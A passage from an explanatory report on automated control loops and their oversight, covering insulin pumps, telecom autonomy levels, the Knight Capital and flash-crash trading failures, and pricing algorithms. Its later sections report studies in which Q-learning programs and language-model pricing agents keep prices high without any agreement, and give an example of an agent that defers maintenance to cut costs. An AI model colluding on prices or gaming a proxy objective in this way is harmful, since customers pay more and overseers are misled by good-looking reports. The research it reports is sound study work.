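Later studies found similar benefits in other age groups. The NHS's *Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* summarises a 16-week trial with 101 children, in which time in range rose from 53% to 67% with the closed loop and from 51% to 55% without it. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* describes a 13-week trial with 102 children aged two to six, in which time in range rose from about 57% to 69% with Control-IQ and barely changed without it. Severe hypoglycaemia occurred at the same rate in both groups, with two episodes among 68 Control-IQ users and one among the other 34 children. One Control-IQ user had ketoacidosis.

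*Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials and finds a benefit of 11.75 percentage points. Low glucose did not fall significantly during the day, so the main argument for Control-IQ is that it controls high glucose.

Results outside trials are also encouraging, though they are weaker evidence. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* covers 9,000 users in Tandem's own database. Their time in the target glucose range rose by more than 10 percentage points, and the improvement lasted all year. The typical user left the loop switched on 94% of the time. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* reports lower rates of severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis than in the past. But diabetes care improved in other ways over the same period, so the pump may account for only part of the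 difference.

Researchers have also tested systems that don't need the patient to dose for meals, which Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) call "fully closed-loop" in *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* tested one on 26 people with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. Each person spent 20 days on the system and 20 days on ordinary insulin therapy. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% without it, though this range was narrower than the one Brown and colleagues used. One person had severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period, while the loop wasn't running. The trial was small and short, and it doesn't show that people with type 1 diabetes could stop entering their meals.

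### Mobile and broadband networks

Telecom operators turned to automation because of volume. Their equipment can raise more alarms in a day than a control room can usefully read, as Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) puts it. Two bodies have defined levels of autonomy for these networks: 3GPP, which writes mobile standards, and TM Forum, an industry association. 3GPP's *Levels of autonomous network* divides the work into five tasks and assigns each to people, the system or both:

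| Level | Carrying out changes | Noticing | Analysing | Deciding | Handling intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

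"Intent" here means the goal the network must meet, such as a minimum speed for rural customers. At Level 4, people still set the goal, and the system can turn it into detailed rules, carry them out and report whether it has met the goal. People are above the loop if they also review those reports and change the goal when necessary. Telecoms Tech News interprets Level 5 to mean that the system sets its own goals. Even at that level, 3GPP gives human-reviewed decisions priority over those the system made.

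The levels don't depend on how often a system acts, so a Level 4 system might act every second or once a night. Level 4 also applies to a single job on one part of a network, such as managing faults on radio masts. An operator can hold a Level 4 certificate for that job and do most of its other work by hand.

Claims of Level 4 autonomy are hard to count. By June 2026, according to Telecoms Tech News, TM Forum had awarded 40 Level 4 validations to 17 operators. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* counts 48 certificates since June 2025, perhaps because it includes equipment and software companies such as ZTE and IBM. Autonomy levels are much lower for whole operators. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* cites a TM Forum survey in which 21% of respondents placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from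 19% a year earlier. It also cites an Accenture study that found 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1.

Both surveys could be accurate if Accenture asked different operators or used a stricter test, but there are other reasons to distrust the higher numbers. TM Forum found its own scoring tool too subjective. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), Blue Planet executives said that operators probably exaggerate their levels in public. Blue Planet sells automation software, so it gains if operators believe they are behind.

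The first Level 4 certificate went to the Danish operator TDC NET for Ericsson software that saves energy at mobile masts. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* gives the companies' figures of about 5% less energy per gigabyte of data and an estimated 800 MWh saved. Energy per gigabyte also tends to fall when customers use more data, because a mast draws power even when few people are using it. The 5% is therefore the strongest evidence for the software if the companies compared these masts with similar ones that ran without it.

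In Australia, Ericsson (2026) announced a certificate for the broadband company NBN Co. The system deals with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and slows wireless broadband. Ericsson says people set the service goal, and an AI agent predicts the trouble, finds its cause and applies a fix, which it can undo automatically. It says this needs no human intervention "in the standard operational flow". That phrase doesn't specify how often non-standard events occur or who handles them.

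Operators make larger claims for their own systems. China Mobile reports that Level 4 cut its back-office maintenance staff by more than 30% and its average repair time by 30%. The Indonesian operator Telkomsel reports that a regional trial reduced lost wireless traffic by 12.6% but improved repair time by only 6%. T-Mobile's technology chief said the company's network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many customers stayed connected because of the adjustments.

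The research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 operators and found none that had removed human reviewers from exceptions, according to Telecoms Tech News.

### What the successes have in common

All three kinds of system work partly because their designers kept difficult decisions out of the loop. Luo and colleagues used fixed rules to set the number of chillers running, because switching one off could cause trouble two hours later. They entirely excluded the order in which chillers start and stop, because its effects took weeks to appear. Control-IQ leaves meal doses to the patient, and network operators send exceptions to staff. These exclusions help show which conditions a loop needs, because designers made them where they thought the loop would perform poorly.

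| Condition | Cooling | Insulin | Networks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable objective close to what people want | Energy use, with limits for comfort | Glucose in range | Varies by job | Necessary, together with the limits |
| Quick feedback | Minutes for most settings | Reading every five minutes | Varies by job | Necessary |
| Reversible or small actions | Reversible | Small | Reversible at NBN Co | One of the two is necessary |
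| Working fallback | Old controller | Patient runs the pump | Undoing the fix, then staff | Necessary |
| Known safe state | Yes | Only for a short time | Often the previous settings | Helps |
| Narrow range of actions | 12 settings | Amount of insulin | Wider, but for one job | Helps |

Proving that a condition is necessary would take examples of failure as well as the three kinds of success, and companies rarely publish their failures. The verdicts therefore rest partly on reasoning about what would happen if a condition were missing.

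The objective, like the battery's revenue, has to be something the system can measure. It doesn't have to cover everything people want, as long as the limits cover the rest. A cooling system that only minimized energy use would turn the chillers off, but limits on water temperature prevent this. For a patient, time in range is a measurable proxy for the long-term aim of avoiding complications. A network operator can measure energy use easily, but customers' satisfaction with their broadband is harder to quantify.

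Feedback has to arrive before mistakes add up to serious harm, and how soon that is depends on the system. Five minutes is quick for a building, which warms slowly, but less quick for insulin, because a dose keeps working after the pump delivers it and a large meal can raise glucose faster than the algorithm can correct it. These delays are a good reason to have patients enter their meals.

The arrangement can work even when actions are irreversible, as long as each one is small. Cooling software can undo a bad setting at the next cycle, but nobody can take insulin back out of the body. The pump therefore makes small adjustments, so that it can respond to the next reading before one poor decision does much damage. The patient gives the meal dose, which is usually larger. A loop whose single actions were both large and irreversible would need limits that never failed.

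The fallback matters because all these loops sometimes stop. The cooling trials fell back on a controller that could already run the plant. During the software suspension, the Control-IQ patients managed their own insulin, which they already knew how to do. As a rough estimate from the comparison group, their glucose would have been in range about 59% of the time instead of 71%, which is worse but not an emergency. If patients who have never dosed by hand come to depend on these pumps, the same fallback will be less safe, which is the skill problem Bainbridge described in chemical plants.

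A fallback is easier to build when a system has a permanently safe state, but insulin delivery works without such a state. Stopping the pump protects against low glucose for a while but eventually causes ketoacidosis. The system therefore needs a state that stays safe long enough for somebody to take over, and a person who will take over in that time.

A narrow range of actions helps mainly by making the limits easier to write, even when the number of possible actions is huge. Luo's 12 settings allowed about 10 million combinations even in coarse steps, and Gamble and Gao mention billions at Google. These remain manageable because every action is a setting of known equipment, with a range that engineers can check. NBN Co's system appears to do a wider variety of things, so a narrow range may not be necessary, though there is little public evidence about that system. Even 12 settings needed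 83 limits and months of revision, and an AI agent with an open-ended task can take actions that nobody thought to list.

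## Harm that outruns human reaction

Cooling software can usually correct a bad setting in its next five-minute cycle, but a trading system can lose millions of dollars in that time. Even if the people above the loop have written reasonable rules and are willing to change them, the damage is done before they can act.

### Estimating the harm

The reaction delay is the time from the start of the harm until the system has stopped. If h is the average harm per minute and D is the reaction delay in minutes, the total harm H is roughly:

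H ≈ h × D

D = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

Splitting the delay into detection, decision and shutdown shows where an organisation should spend its effort. At the payments firm whose bad rule produced 1,000 wrong payments a day, staff might not notice the problem until the monthly review. Suppose the director then takes a day to decide what to do and an hour to switch the rule off. Detection accounts for nearly all of the delay, so a faster off switch would prevent almost none of the wrong payments, while a weekly report would prevent about 15,000.

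The estimate assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate and ends when the system stops. Both assumptions can be false in practice, as they were in the best-documented case.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, trading software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital ran out of control for about 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. Knight normally accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, set out its findings in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

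The software was a router that split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter tracked the shares Power Peg traded and stopped it when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

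In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, and reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already filled. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

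Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account for trades the firm's systems couldn't match to orders. They couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, didn't show the account's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

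A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute. At that rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The true saving could have been larger or smaller, because the router probably caused greater losses per minute once the other seven servers were also involved, and because the $460 million is what Knight eventually lost on its unwanted shares, not a running total from that morning. When the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back.

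The SEC's order suggests that most of the 45 minutes went on working out what was wrong, since senior staff saw the positions early, though it doesn't give separate times for the three parts of the delay. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A standing instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would probably have prevented more of the loss than a better screen.

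The people above the loop had earlier chances to prevent the loss. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its controls would stop wrong orders from other systems. In its compliance reviews, Knight listed the existing controls but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the yearly certificate on those controls.

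Knight's router was ordinary automation, not AI, but the lesson applies to AI too because the estimate depends only on how fast a system does harm and how long people take to stop it. AI could make that delay longer. Repeatedly buying the same shares for a completed order is plainly a fault once somebody sees it, but a large position built up by a learned strategy might be a fault or a good trade, and staff would need time to decide which.

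### The flash crash

Even when every system works as its owner intended, harm can happen faster than people can react. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, suddenly fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, reported their investigation of the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), but the two commissions took no position on their staff's conclusions. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited version of the report's summary.

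At 2:32 that afternoon, with markets already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The company used an algorithm whose objective was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or on how quickly the sale could be completed.

High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, which combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, the company had needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000.

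The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, the exchange accepts new orders during such a pause and matches them against waiting stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on switching it off.

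CME Group, which owns the exchange, says the pause helped the recovery, and points out that share prices kept falling in the stock market, which had no such safeguard. This is reasonable evidence, though it comes from the safeguard's owner and concerns a single afternoon. FIA reports that far fewer orders were waiting in the E-Mini market after the pause than before it, so trading had steadied without returning to normal. But the last fall took only 15 seconds, so a person who noticed it would hardly have had time to telephone the exchange.

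### Limits at the system's own speed

The practical reply to this gap is to have machines enforce the stop. Markets use several kinds of limit:

- A loss cap stops a system that has lost more than a set amount. A position cap does the same for the amount it holds.
- A rate limit restricts how many orders or messages a system can send in a given time.
- A price band, also called a price collar, blocks orders at prices too far from the current one.
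- A trading halt stops everybody from trading a product for a while.

A loss cap changes the estimate. If C is the cap, s is the time from reaching the cap until the system stops, and h is now the highest rate of harm during that time, then:

H ≤ C + h × s

Suppose Knight had set a loss cap of $5 million that automatically shut off the router, and the router took two seconds to stop. At $10 million a minute, Knight would have lost about $5.3 million. If the cap had only alerted staff, who then took ten minutes to stop the router, Knight would have lost about $105 million. Nearly all the benefit of the cap comes from the automatic shutoff.

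Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

The bound also depends on measuring the loss correctly, which would have been difficult that morning because Knight's own trades were moving prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. When a firm's buying pushes up a share's price, the shares it already holds look more valuable, and the loss may appear only when it tries to sell them. A position cap avoids this problem.

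An even simpler check would have compared the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. The SEC noted that Knight had no such control. This check could have blocked the first surplus order without anyone having to guess the right loss limit.

Knight had a price band that kept orders within 9.5% of the best price available when the router received them. It could not stop a fault that sent too many orders at ordinary prices. It also did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders.

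### The duties of automated traders

American brokers already had to keep automatic limits when Knight failed. The SEC's market access rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires controls reasonably designed to prevent orders above preset credit or capital thresholds and erroneous orders, such as duplicates. Brokers must review the whole system at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that it complies. Knight's certificate said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice.

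Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, still finds weaknesses at other firms. Its *Market Access Rule* guidance lists several, including unreasonable capital thresholds and price controls that leave out certain types of order.

The European Union's rules prescribe the controls in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to set limits on prices, order sizes, positions and the number of messages before an algorithm starts trading. Knight was an American firm and the regulation came later, but a comparison shows which part of its failure each duty addresses:

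| Duty in the EU | Knight on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Somebody chosen by senior management reviews each material change | Nobody checked the technician's installation |
| The system switches itself off after a set number of repeated executions | The router kept sending orders |
| Staff receive alerts within five seconds | The monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts |
| The firm can immediately cancel all orders that have not yet traded | Cancelling would not have reversed the 4 million trades |

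After a system switches itself off, only a designated member of staff can turn it back on, much as in the cooling trials. This keeps a person in the loop for the restart, when there is time to think, without slowing the shutdown.

Exchanges and other trading venues must also set limits, which can catch what a firm's own controls miss. *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, in the handbook of the FCA, the British financial regulator, requires venues to limit the flow of orders and to raise alerts within five seconds.

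In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, addressed AI in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA acknowledges that the existing trading rules don't specifically mention AI. It asks firms to account for the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they design their limits, and to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

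Two other points in the briefing apply with or without AI. ESMA expects firms to check the combined size of child orders as well as each order separately, to prevent loops. That would address the fault in Knight's router, where each child order could look acceptable by itself. ESMA also treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm chooses something such as the price or timing, even if a trader approves every order, so a firm can't avoid the automatic limits by adding human approval.

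### When stopping is not enough

Automatic halts can themselves do harm. On 6 May 2010, many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had their trading software pause at about the same time because prices had moved too far. The pauses gave staff time to check whether the prices were real and how much risk their firm was carrying. But a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market completely. Some went back to trading by hand and could cover only a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

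Sell orders kept arriving with hardly anyone left to buy. Some shares traded for a penny, and others for as much as $100,000. Within 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. These separate pauses mostly removed buyers, unlike the five-second pause in futures, which had stopped buyers and sellers together.

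Regulators responded by making pauses in share trading simultaneous too. Under a pilot scheme that began in June 2010, trading in a share stopped across all US markets for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. The EU regulation requires each firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. Each firm can plan its own shutdown but can't know how many others will shut down in the same minute.

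Thresholds are also difficult to set because somebody has to choose them before knowing what the failure will look like. The American stock market had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the Flash Crash did not trigger any of them. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause in futures trading had worked well but worried that it might be too short if major news broke.

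Tightening every threshold isn't enough. Suppose a firm can afford to lose $5 million in a day, but its normal trading loses more than that on one day in 20. A $5 million cap would stop the system about a dozen times a year when nothing was wrong, and the traders would soon ask for a higher cap. The firm would do better to trade in smaller amounts, which reduces both its ordinary losses and the rate of harm when something does go wrong.

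ESMA expects firms to count how often their limits take effect and to revise them. It also considers it good practice, where feasible, to update limits during the day as market conditions change. These updates can keep limits relevant, but a limit that loosens automatically in a turbulent market may stop protecting the firm just when it needs protection. A sensible compromise would let software tighten limits on its own but require people to approve any loosening. ESMA already expects risk and compliance staff to take part in any change to the firmest limits, which traders cannot override alone.

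Some systems, including insulin pumps, have no permanently safe stopped state. Knight's router was another, because the firm still owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares after it stopped. For such systems, the bound needs another term for the harm that continues after the stop:

H ≤ C + h × s + harm after stopping

The EU regulation therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage the orders and positions that remain. A position cap also helps here, because it limits what is left over. If Knight had stopped with $5 million of unwanted shares, it could have sold them without much trouble.

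None of this helps when a single action can do unacceptable harm, such as killing someone. The tolerable cap is then zero, and the limit has to block the action before it happens, as the battery's safety filter does. If nobody can specify in advance which actions to block, the system shouldn't act without a person's approval.

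## Harm from systems that stay within their limits

Pricing software that charges drivers a few cents too much per litre of petrol can run for years, whereas someone notices within the hour when a router loses $10 million a minute. The software stays within every limit and its owner's reports look good, so nobody has a reason to turn it off, and a faster off switch wouldn't help.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a manager can have full command of her software without being in control, because the software may reliably achieve something she didn't want.

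### Four causes

Sometimes the objective is a poor measure of what people want. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives the example of an AI agent that is rewarded for cutting costs and therefore puts off necessary maintenance. Its monthly figures would keep improving until a machine broke.

The limits may also fail to cover a harm. Suppose a delivery firm's routing software has to keep to speed limits and drivers' legal hours. It finds a shortcut past a primary school and sends 300 vans a day along it. Nobody at the firm thought to limit the number of vans per street, and the firm's reports cover only fuel and punctuality, which have both improved.

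A limit that was right when people set it can become wrong later. The finance director sent payments above £10,000 to the clerk because padded bills were usually larger than that. Once suppliers learn that the software pays smaller invoices without a check, dishonest ones can split a padded bill into instalments of £9,500. The rule then catches far fewer padded bills, even though neither it nor the software has changed. Chin and colleagues include the ability to reset goals in their account of control for this kind of reason.

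Finally, several systems can do harm together while each keeps within its own limits. Ten batteries, each allowed to charge at 2.4 MW, could all start when the price drops and put 24 MW on a local power line built for 15 MW. Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office told Fortune about a similar risk in finance. Many AI models learn from the same data, so if a few companies supply most trading tools, large numbers of investors could buy at the same time.

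Pricing software can combine these causes. Its objective is profit, which suits the seller better than the customer. Its limits rarely include the price customers would have paid under stronger competition, which depends partly on rivals' software.

### How pricing software can learn not to compete

Two petrol stations face each other across a road. If they compete hard, each earns £60 a day. If both charge what a single owner of both would charge, each earns £100. Either station could then earn £140 for a day by undercutting the other. Economists use the £60 outcome as the competitive benchmark because neither station could earn more that day by changing only its own price.

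How much a station gains from undercutting depends on how quickly its rival responds. Suppose the rival cuts its own price the next day, and both stations earn £60 a day for four days until prices recover. The station that cut first earns £380 over the five days, compared with £500 if it had left its price alone. If the rival had taken four days to notice, the first station would have earned £620. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that software can detect and answer a price cut very quickly, which leaves little to gain from making one.

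Managers who agreed to keep prices high would be running a cartel. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simulated firms can reach high prices without any agreement. Their programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run profit it expects from charging price a in situation s. The situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices per firm there are 225 situations and 15 choices in each, so the table has 3,375 entries. After every round the program updates the entry it has just used:

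new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × best Q in the next situation]

Here π is the profit from that round, α is the weight on new experience, and δ is the weight on future profit (0.95 in the main simulations). At first the program picks prices at random, then it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

A price cut raises a program's profit immediately, but the rival then charges less, and the program's highest estimate of long-run profit falls. After enough rounds, the estimates can favour leaving the price high. In the simulations, the programs typically responded to a cut by lowering prices for a while and then gradually raising them again.

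Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a share of the distance between competition and monopoly:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ was between 70% and 90% across the main settings, so the two petrol stations would each earn £88 to £96 a day. High prices appeared mainly when programs could remember price cuts and expect to lose by making them. Δ fell to 16% when the programs put little weight on the future (δ = 0.35), and programs with no memory of past prices also came close to competing. These results are evidence against the explanation that the programs had simply learned badly.

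### Petrol stations in Germany and Sweden

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report what they describe as the first empirical study of how adopting such software affected competition.

Stations don't announce which software they use, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, say they used four markers: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

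A simple comparison between adopters and other stations could mislead, because owners who expect good profits may be more willing to buy software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand. A brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology, and its decision shouldn't depend much on conditions around any one station.

In the published results, the software raised margins (the difference between price and cost) only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Clark and Ershov, describing the version the journal had accepted, put the overall increase at roughly 15%. In the small markets where every station adopted the software, the increase was almost 40% compared with markets where none did. An earlier working paper by Assad and co-authors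 reported increases of 9% overall and 28% in markets with two stations, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

This pattern points to weaker competition, because software that merely forecast demand better should also have helped stations with no rivals. Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. But the study can't show whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

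If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Few drivers would notice. The station's owner would see higher profits in her monthly report and would have no reason to change the settings.

Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, found that in Sweden between 2021 and 2023, by contrast, margins were somewhat lower on average at stations with AI. He had detailed records of which station used which algorithm and when, so he didn't have to infer adoption. But only a handful of stations used AI, and in the small German markets margins rose only when every station adopted it, so the two studies may be compatible.

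### Language models that set prices

A Q-learning program needs a long period of trial and error, but a firm can use a language model immediately because the model has already learned a good deal about business from its training text.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told pairs of agents in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices and did not know that their rival was a computer. They quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. The same happened with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in a 2026 revision.

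Small differences in wording had large effects. One set of instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could sell more. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. A manager choosing between the two texts could easily think they meant the same thing.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices. They reset a simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's reasoning with text about avoiding price wars from another session, and ran the simulation again. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the replacement.

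Identical agents may be unusual in real markets. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar experiments with the open-source model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the sellers. A "patient" agent is instructed to care about future profit, and a short-sighted one is not.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
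| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers brought prices down, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed it. A regulator therefore can't assume that a market is competitive just because its firms use models of different sizes.

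The way a firm connects a model to the market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared two types of pricing agent. The first type saw both sellers' prices from recent rounds and set a new price each round. The second received a summary and updated its pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds. Pairs of the first type kept prices high, while pairs of the second moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and its instructions can miss what determines the price.

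### How far the simulations apply

Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle at the midpoint of their settings. At one price change every five minutes, that is about eight years. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) argues that Q-learning can reach collusive outcomes only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. It also objects that the simulations commit competitors to using the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that the timescale was an open issue but noted that their programs began to raise prices much earlier.

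The result also depends on the algorithm and the market. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. When two UCB programs faced each other, prices stayed near the maximum. In Calvano and colleagues' market, customers had some preference between the products, so a seller who charged slightly more kept some of its customers. This makes high prices easier to sustain.

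The objection about time mostly doesn't apply to language models, since Fish and colleagues' agents needed no training period. The objection about identical rivals still applies and, judging by Keppo and colleagues' table, seems serious.

Prices can also rise without anything that resembles collusion. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay use a model to show that this can happen when one firm updates its prices faster than another. If the slower firm knows that the faster one will respond to whatever it charges, it has less to gain from a low price. In the model, the resulting prices fall between those of firms that choose simultaneously and those of firms that take turns.

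People may collude without software too, so high prices in a simulation don't show that software raises prices above what people would charge. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared the two by putting people in the same experimental market as the algorithms. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as more firms used an algorithm. With three, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

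The simulations show that pricing software can keep prices high without instructions to do so, but not how often it does. The German study is better evidence of actual harm, though it can't show what the programs had learned.

### What competition law covers

Competition law mostly targets agreements, and two programs can separately learn to keep prices high without one. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts such software on its own would not break the law in most jurisdictions. Firms that agree to fix prices and use software to do it already break the law.

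American lawsuits have focused on competitors that use the same software supplier. An article for the American Antitrust Institute (2025) lists cases about rental housing (RealPage and Yardi), hotels (Cendyn and Caesars) and health insurers' payments (MultiPlan). In each, the plaintiffs alleged that competitors gave private data to one pricing company and accepted the prices it recommended. Sharing sensitive price data through a common supplier can be illegal, especially if the data are detailed, private or about future prices. According to Keppo and colleagues, the US Justice Department's case against RealPage was aimed at this kind of sharing.

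Two petrol stations with different suppliers would probably fall outside these cases, especially in Germany, where the law makes petrol prices public. Their software can track every rival's prices without anyone sharing private data, and drivers pay the same high price as they would if private data were shared.

Prosecutors have nevertheless warned companies not to use their software as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad was describing what a company should understand about its own pricing technology. His speech did not make high prices illegal when software learns to set them independently.

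Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets before firms use it, and flag programs that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. Given what Bichler and colleagues found, such a test would have to reproduce how the firm feeds data to the software. A firm could also explicitly instruct its software not to collude, since Keppo and colleagues found that language-model agents respond to such instructions. But this might reduce the firm's profit, and the people above the loop usually answer to shareholders rather than customers.

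### What an average hides

A review can miss harm even when the people above the loop want to find it. Suppose the finance director tells the payment software to save as much money as possible and to pay every invoice within 60 days. Large suppliers offer discounts for early payment and small ones can't afford to, so the software pays the large suppliers sooner and the small ones later:

| | Share of invoices | Days to payment before | Days to payment after |
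|---|---|---|---|
| Large suppliers | 90% | 30 | 24 |
| Small suppliers | 10% | 30 | 54 |
| All suppliers | 100% | 30 | 27 |

The director's report shows an average payment time of 27 days, three fewer than before, and no late invoices. But small suppliers now wait 24 days longer, and some may have to borrow to pay their staff.

In Friberg's Swedish results, petrol stations using AI pricing software had lower margins overall but charged relatively higher prices during the afternoon peak in demand. Someone who always fills up after work could therefore be worse off because of software that benefits drivers on average.

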